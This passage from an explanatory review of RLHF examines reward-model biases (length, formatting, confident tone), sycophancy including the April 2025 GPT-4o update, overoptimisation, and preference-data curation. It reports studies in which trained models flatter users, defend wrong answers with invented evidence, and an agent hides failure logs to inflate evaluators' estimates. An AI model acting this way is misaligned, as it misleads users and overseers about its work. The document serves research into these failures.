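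The high correlation measures how much of the variation in scores follows length, not how much people care about length. A model that has learned little else will show a high correlation even if its bonus for length is small, and this one matched only 61.5% of held-out choices. Length is much easier for a network to detect than truth. When the researchers tracked individual pairs during training, the predictions that became confident mostly favored the longer answer, including the confident mistakes.

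Longer answers can also be better because they can contain more information. To test how much of RLHF's benefit came from length, Singhal and colleagues trained a policy with a reward that depended only on length. On WebGPT questions, LLM judges standing in for annotators preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. These judges may favour length, so the result casts more doubt on using them to measure progress than on the quality of the answers.

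The researchers also removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. Balancing the data seems to work when the remaining pairs contain another signal the model can learn.

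### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone hides factual errors. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and statements that contradicted the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

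In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

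Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this could be because assertive answers seem better or because better answers tend to sound assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which its developers trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. The comparison with expert judgments is stronger evidence, although the experts were the researchers themselves.

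### What recent datasets reward

Those experiments used models from 2023 and looked for biases the researchers already suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identified features from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a network to break the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, had an LLM describe each feature in words, and estimated how much each one changed an answer's win rate with length held constant. The table shows some of these changes in percentage points.

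| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes between chatbots) | Headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts firm opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
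| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits criticism | +12 |

On LMArena, formatting strongly affects which answers people prefer, even after adjusting for length. The effect of confidence varies, since Reddit users favour firm answers and PRISM participants mark down firm opinions. *HH-RLHF* annotators dislike uncertainty, but this is hard to interpret because the feature covers both honest doubt and evasion, and an evasive answer may deserve to lose. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results show what people reward but not how often they choose a false answer.

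*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, made on a 100-point scale. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length went with 5.6 more points, the largest effect of any feature measured. Lists and headings added 1.9 points. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, though the density of names and numbers had almost no relation to how factual an answer seemed. But the median answer was only 57 words long, so some of the longer ones may have been more complete.

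Other results suggest smaller or less uniform biases. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that voters in general arena data do not favour politeness, unlike annotators in other datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that in HH-RLHF, simple features such as length had weak effects on their own, but combinations of them influenced what reward models learned.

Training on human comparisons can even reduce a reward model's bonus for style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) compared two versions of a reward model, one with HH-RLHF added to its training data. With the extra data, the bonus for harmless text rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The second version still ranked 26% of pairs differently from the annotators. On the pairs where both versions differed from the annotators, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators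 only 34% of the time, so some of the annotators' labels may be wrong.

### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues designed RM-Bench (2024) to test directly whether a reward model would favor style over truth, which none of these analyses does. Each prompt comes with a correct answer and an answer containing a subtle error, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

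| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In a "hard" comparison, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for being correct and 0.8 points for each step up in style. It will get all the easy and normal comparisons right and all the hard ones wrong, for an average accuracy of 67%. A conventional test that mixes the three types could make this model look reasonably good.

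Even the best reward models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model can score this low because style outweighed correctness, or because it cannot detect the error at all and has a slight bias toward formatting. In the second case, it will also score only about 50% on the normal comparisons, so the gap between normal and hard accuracy is a better measure of stylistic bias than the hard score alone.

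### Sycophancy

Annotators may also favour answers that agree with the user. A model trained on these preferences may then endorse a user's mistaken belief or abandon a correct answer when the user objects, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Other things being equal, annotators were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and such agreement was among the best predictors of their choices.

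Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on a set of common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare statement of the truth 95% of the time. When the truthful answer also explained the mistake, the model still scored the sycophantic answer higher almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human judges chose the truthful explanation more often, but they also sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer. The 95% figure is less damning than it sounds, because a flat contradiction without reasons is not very helpful.

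Shapira and colleagues tested how common such errors are across public reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling with a different set of answers. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

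More data would not fix this, since the theory already assumes unlimited comparisons. Whether agreeing or correcting answers score higher on average depends on the average log-odds with which annotators choose agreeing answers over correcting ones, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine tenths of such pairs, but only 1% of the time on the rest because the error is obvious. They choose agreeing answers in 54% of comparisons overall, yet correcting answers get a slightly higher average score.

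Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards answers that share the prompt writer's views is strongest when the writer also judges the answers. Someone who holds a misconception will tend to favour an answer that repeats it, while an independent annotator may not share the misconception. If so, collecting choices from other people would help, but the researchers did not test this.

Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and that optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters through successive training stages. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards a claim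 in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger.

The tendency to give in to a user's objection appeared later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most of the untuned models kept at least 80% of their correct answers, even those they had given with little confidence. After further training, the released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence correct answers. Tülu 3 models gave in most after learning to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and could not identify which part of each training recipe was responsible.

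### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. After the update was completed on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. The company had already conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

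Critics often cite this episode against RLHF, but it involved thumbs-up ratings rather than paid pairwise comparisons. These ratings come from users who choose when to respond, see only one answer, and usually wrote the prompt themselves, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. The account omits what the main reward signal consisted of, so the episode doesn't show whether annotators' comparisons were at fault. It does show that user approval can rise while an answer gets worse.

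User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to launch the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched because of the positive results. It has since said it will block launches over such concerns even when user tests look good.

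### Wrong answers that become more convincing

An evaluator who doesn't want flattery can still miss an error, and a policy trained on approval can learn to produce errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge either programs written to solve coding problems or answers to questions about long passages. They knew the correct results, so they could compare people's approval with correctness.

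After RLHF, evaluators approved more answers, but no more of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programs. On the reading questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and consistent but false arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that evaluators tried.

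Nobody had told the model to mislead people. Its training rewarded approval, and people approve of an error that persuades them just as they approve of a correct answer. The time limit matters, since people with an hour would probably have caught more errors. But annotators who judge many answers also have limited time, and the tasks developers most want help with are often the slowest to check.

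### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Evaluators can't catch some errors because they don't see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what a system did, such as the final log of a long computing task. These evaluators are otherwise rational, in that they estimate the value of what probably happened and choose accordingly.

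For example, an AI agent tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 to the user and a reported failure is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −2, because the user goes on to rely on a program that does not work. The agent can suppress its log, and evaluators who see an empty log believe there is a 90% chance that the installation succeeded.

| Outcome | What the evaluator sees | Value the evaluator expects | True value |
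|---|---|---|---|
| Success, log shown | Success message | 10 | 10 |
| Failure, log shown | Error message | 0 | 0 |
| Success, log suppressed | Empty log | 8.8 | 10 |
| Failure, log suppressed | Empty log | 8.8 | −2 |

If the reward model learns the evaluators' expectations as scores, a policy that always shows its log scores 5 on average, which matches its true average. A policy that always suppresses its log scores 8.8 on average, but its true average is 4. Training therefore favours hiding the failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy gains by making evaluators overestimate its performance.

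Showing the log would score higher on average if evaluators were more suspicious and put the chance that an empty log means success below about 58%. But an agent that can react to a failure after it happens gains from hiding the failure unless evaluators put that chance below 17%.

The same evaluators can also reward unnecessary effort. Suppose a detailed log takes up user time worth 1 point. Evaluators then give 9 points to a success with a detailed log and 8.8 to an empty log, although a success with an empty log is actually worth 10. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that whenever training on such judgments leads to a worse policy than the best one available, the policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Developers can sometimes correct the scores if they know what evaluators saw and believed. In other cases, several sets of values fit the choices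 equally well.

### Helping people choose better

The natural remedy is to give annotators more skill, time and information. Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained annotators with good incentives. They also checked carefully themselves and found errors that crowdworkers had missed. Experts make fewer mistakes from lack of knowledge, but they still disagree with one another and can judge only what they can see.

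Developers can also make facts easier to check. In the WebGPT project (2021), Nakano and colleagues had the model browse the web and collect references for its answers, so that annotators could verify claims without researching everything themselves. But Singhal and colleagues later found the strongest dependence on length in this dataset. References help annotators catch false claims, but a reward model trained on their judgments may still learn an easier signal, such as length.

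An AI assistant can point out errors for the annotator to confirm. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone. Such help leaves the decision with a person and could reduce the problem Wen and colleagues found. In the installation example, it would help only if the assistant could read the suppressed log.

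Where developers already know about a bias, they can subtract it from the score. To stop training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues deduct a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

For the confident opening described earlier, the same formula gives a penalty of 0.20, which exactly cancels the bonus. The researchers prove that their correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not test it in training. It also needs a detector that reliably identifies agreement with a user's false beliefs. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Such a penalty also does not correct biases that nobody has identified.

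### Are preferences the right target?

All these remedies assume that a fully informed choice would be the right thing to learn. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target even when developers measure them perfectly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the values behind a choice may have no common scale. Someone choosing between a kinder and a more candid reply to a grieving friend might find that neither is better, but that they are not equally good either. A forced choice still produces a gap between two scores, as if the person had weighed kindness against candour in the same units. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational agent must behave as if it maximised a single utility function, so they do not regard the lack of a common scale as a defect in the person.

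Some critics propose that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For example, pupils may prefer a tutor who gives them the answers, even after someone explains the consequences, but a good tutor will still make them work. On this view, an assistant that gives users whatever they prefer can fail at its job even if everyone involved is well informed.

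Defenders of RLHF can answer that annotators rarely report what they personally want. Developers give them guidelines and ask which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, so their choices already express judgments about how an assistant should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept much of this, because they mainly object to treating such data as a measure of human preferences. But treating comparisons as judgments against a standard changes what counts as an error. A sincere, well-informed annotator can still apply the standard wrongly, and developers have to state the standard before they can check for such mistakes.

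Negotiated standards have some of the same problems. People disagree about what a good assistant should do. Even after they agree on a standard, somebody has to decide whether a particular answer meets it, and confident prose can mislead that person too.

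## What happens when a policy is trained hard against the learned score?

Even if every recorded choice were right, a reward model would be an approximation learned from a limited sample of answers. Developers usually test it on similar answers, where it may do well. Training pushes the policy towards the answers that score highest, and an answer can do so because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder the policy is trained against the score, the more overrated answers it produces. Overoptimisation begins when the score keeps rising but real quality does not.

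### How selection finds the errors

Suppose a reward model's score for each answer is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model ranks the better answer higher in 75% of random pairs. If developers keep the highest-scoring of 100 answers, its score is about 3.5 points above average, but half of that lead is error. Choosing from more answers still raises quality, but only half as much as it raises the score.

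Rare, large errors do more harm. Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly correctly, and their quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining answer contains an invented citation and is worth −2, but the reward model scores it 5.

| Answers sampled (n) | Chance that the sample includes an invented citation | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
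|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

This reward model orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so it would score far above the first one on an ordinary accuracy test. Yet best-of-1,000 sampling with it does slightly worse than taking one answer at random, because the sampling repeatedly selects the answer with the largest scoring error.

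Both examples are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In regressional Goodhart, ordinary noise inflates the winning score. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual answers where the link between score and quality no longer holds. For example, longer answers may always be better within the training data, but the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond that range.

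### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

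The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting model, and fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early rate of improvement, and $\beta$, which is not the weight of the KL penalty, sets how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back at about 2.7 times that distance.

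For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, quality peaks at a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near zero divergence, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger proxies led to less overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed almost constant as the proxy grew, while $\beta$ fell smoothly. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

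Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Overoptimization also occurs with DPO, which trains the policy without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

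### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

While $K$ is the smaller term, the comparisons still contain information the policy has not used, but once $\log M$ is smaller, they provide no more reliable information for further optimisation. The formula implies that the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, rising by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and increasing to 3 million would add another 9%.

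The proof assumes that true quality follows a bell curve, and its upper limit applies however developers use the comparisons. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model and labelled up to 300,000 pairs. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and recorded the highest gold score each reached. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

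They then tested noisy labels by drawing each choice at random from a Bradley–Terry model of the gold scores, which flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The peak still followed a similar curve for the two proxy sizes tested, though the fit was looser, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ were again hard to tell apart. This supports the defence that random errors average out, but the flips fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality and did not consistently favour any style. The fit also describes only the shape of the curve, not how much the noise lowered quality. They used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

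### Why held-out accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, which Lambert and Calandra (2023) put at typically 60–75%. Their paper, *The Alignment Ceiling*, argues that this is one case of a wider "objective mismatch". Developers train the reward model to predict choices, train the policy to raise the score, and evaluate the finished system with other tests. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next, though developers assume it carries over. As a symptom, the paper cites a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

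Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) show that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best available one. The invented citation is a simple example, since the error affects only one answer in 1,000 but heavy selection usually picks one of those answers.

A reward model's accuracy still partly predicts the quality of the policy trained against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model for the others. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Yet proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies, with some showing almost no decline under heavy optimisation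 and others declining clearly.

Accuracy was a better guide for reinforcement learning when the test compared excellent answers with middling ones. For best-of-n, which searched less aggressively, comparing middling answers with poor ones worked better. A useful test therefore has to cover the range of quality that optimisation will reach. The ten reward models differed only in their flipped labels, so other kinds of error might weaken the correlations further.

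Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training very slow, because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model ranks every answer correctly but scores all the policy's likely answers between 0.50 and 0.51. The policy then gets almost no signal about which answers to favour. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores over the starting policy's answers. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit on training time is 10 times longer.

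To test this, they treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained proxies on different mixtures of answers from the starting policy and from UltraFeedback. They also made a flattened version of the true reward, which ranked all answers in the same order but shrank the gaps between their scores.

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
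|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy, 25% UltraFeedback | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly when trained on the flattened reward than on the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the flattened model, which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

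These results concern the speed of learning, and an inaccurate proxy's advantage can be temporary. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. High variance also doesn't help if the reward model spreads out its scores for bad reasons. In a second experiment, training against the public reward model with the highest variance raised that model's score the most but did not produce the best policies. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

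### When a KL penalty fails

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked only as a form of early stopping. It halted the policy at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one answer in a billion from the starting model scores above 1,000, with an average of 1,500, purely because of error. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by 15, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Now suppose one answer in $10^{15}$ scores above 100,000, with an average of 150,000. Giving those answers 0.01% of the time also raises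 the average by 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0024.

By producing outputs with rarer and more extreme scoring errors, the policy can raise its score without limit, with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality. In the formula for the best policy, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every penalty weight $\beta$, so no best policy exists. If the chance of a score above $t$ fell as $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain of 15 would require a divergence of about 15.

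The reward models in use when Kwa and colleagues wrote probably did not have this problem. Scores from the two open models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of about 13. But their search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and future rewards may behave differently. Developers can cap the score to rule out extreme errors, but a cap also hides real differences between very good answers.

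Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. Real policies still overoptimise, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because the errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model might judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores could still go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so light tails alone do not make a KL penalty safe.

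### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. Gao and colleagues could see when quality peaked because they had a gold score. A developer has only the proxy score, which keeps rising, and so needs fresh judgments of the policy's answers during training to find the peak. Even stopping exactly at the peak only limits the damage, because the proxy's errors remain.

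### Collecting fresh comparisons

Repeating RLHF with comparisons of the current policy's answers adds overrated answers to the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues calculate from their fitted curve that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to four adds $1.39\,\beta d$, but going from four to eight adds half as much. The calculation assumes that each round follows the same curve.

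Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of annotators and labelling 1,000 prompts per round. After one round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training on all the accumulated comparisons worked best, but using only the latest batch was also much better than a single round, so the benefit came partly from the data being fresh.

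Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version. Policies that restarted each round from the original model did best, although restarting discards earlier progress. Those that continued from an overoptimised policy often failed to recover. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger systems.

### Combining several reward models

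If reward models make different mistakes, developers can train several and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose four models give one answer 1 point and a fifth gives it 5, while all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 1.8, but a rule that ranks answers by their lowest score picks the second. Another rule subtracts from the average a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores, which is 2.56 for the first answer and 0 for the second.

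Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. With 25% of the labels flipped, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation for best-of-n up to 12,500 samples and improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single model. Overoptimisation still occurred with simple averaging. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation, but a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance.

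Ensembles cannot remove mistakes that all their members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, but some exploits survived because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that its members' average reward would produce. If that average is biased, adding members only brings the policy closer to the biased target.

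### What comes from people and what comes from the proxy

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels came from a single judge whose choices were correct by definition, yet the policies still overoptimised. This part of the problem comes from fitting a network to a finite sample of judgments and then searching for outputs that the network scores highly. It would remain even if developers replaced the annotators with a better judge but still trained a proxy on that judge's choices.

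Human comparisons add to the problem because they contain noise and are expensive to collect in large numbers. In tests by Coste and colleagues, policies trained against a simple average of reward models overoptimised when the labels were noisy but not when they were clean. People may also choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues say that their design leaves out this gap between labels and human intent, so their curves may understate the total loss.

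Developers may also miss that loss if they test the trained policy by human approval, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, was already the training signal.

Fresh comparisons help only if annotators can recognise the proxy's errors. In the earlier example, answers with an invented citation make up one in 1,000 ordinary samples but win 63% of best-of-1,000 selections. If developers collect comparisons of the winning answers, annotators who check the citation will teach the next reward model to score such answers lower, while those who find it convincing will confirm the high score.

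## Do the objections hold for carefully curated comparisons?

Many of the datasets that critics cite contain one judgment per pair, with little checking. Defenders of human comparisons reply that careful curation removes most of the problems. The reply is hard to assess because the word "curation" covers four different practices:

- Developers screen annotators, hiring people with relevant knowledge and dropping those whose work is poor.
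- They give annotators guidelines and tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code.
- They filter the pairs, removing those whose labels look doubtful.
- They relabel pairs, replacing the recorded choice with a new one from a person or a model.

Screening and guidance change how people judge. Filtering and relabelling are applied after people have judged and affect which judgments reach the reward model, so they can make a dataset look better without improving anyone's judgment.

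### What outsiders can inspect

The main open examples of human judgments curated under a published protocol are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 annotators rated the answers in 10,681 pairs. Three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than 2 points. HelpSteer3 has 40,476 pairs and used more than 6,400 annotators. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. Annotators could search the web but not use language models. Other open collections, such as HH-RLHF and the public votes from LMArena, had much looser controls.

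Large developers publish little about their preference data. *HelpSteer2* notes that Meta disclosed only that it used over a million comparisons for Llama 2, and for Llama 3 gave a single total of 10 million samples that combined preference data with example answers. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of most frontier models do not release their preference pairs. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the best private data avoids the problems found in public data.

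Open data shows that a small, careful dataset can beat a large, careless one. The HelpSteer2 paper compares four human-labelled datasets by training the same 70-billion-parameter model on each and testing it on RewardBench. Accuracy was 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, 73.9% with HH-RLHF, 79.1% with the volunteer-made Open Assistant and 88.8% with HelpSteer2, which has less than a tenth as many pairs as HH-RLHF. Curation may not explain all of the improvement, because stronger language models wrote the answers in HelpSteer2.

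### How filtering raises agreement

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, measured agreement at each stage of filtering. Three to five annotators compared the two answers in each pair on a six-grade scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgments. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments per pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart. It reached 0.878 when they also dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average grade rounded to zero. The two exclusions together removed about 30% of the pairs.

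When annotators choose between two answers, keeping only the three most similar votes could produce agreement even if they chose at random. If five people flip coins to choose between A and B, at least three must choose the same answer, so the three most similar votes are always unanimous. Six grades and smaller panels weaken this effect but do not remove it.

The rule can also turn a split panel into a strong preference. Suppose two annotators grade the first answer "much better", one grades it "better", and two grade the second answer "much better". The rule treats the last two as outliers, and the dataset records that the first answer is much better.

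Filtering of this kind raises agreement by removing disagreements from the data. The public HelpSteer2 release omits the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators differed most, and about half of all the annotations collected. A reward model trained on the filtered pairs gets few examples in which two answers should score about the same, so it has little chance to learn to recognize contested pairs. The HelpSteer2 team acknowledged that some differences came from taste rather than misunderstanding, and chose its cut-off to balance reducing noise against losing data.

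### Biases that survive curation

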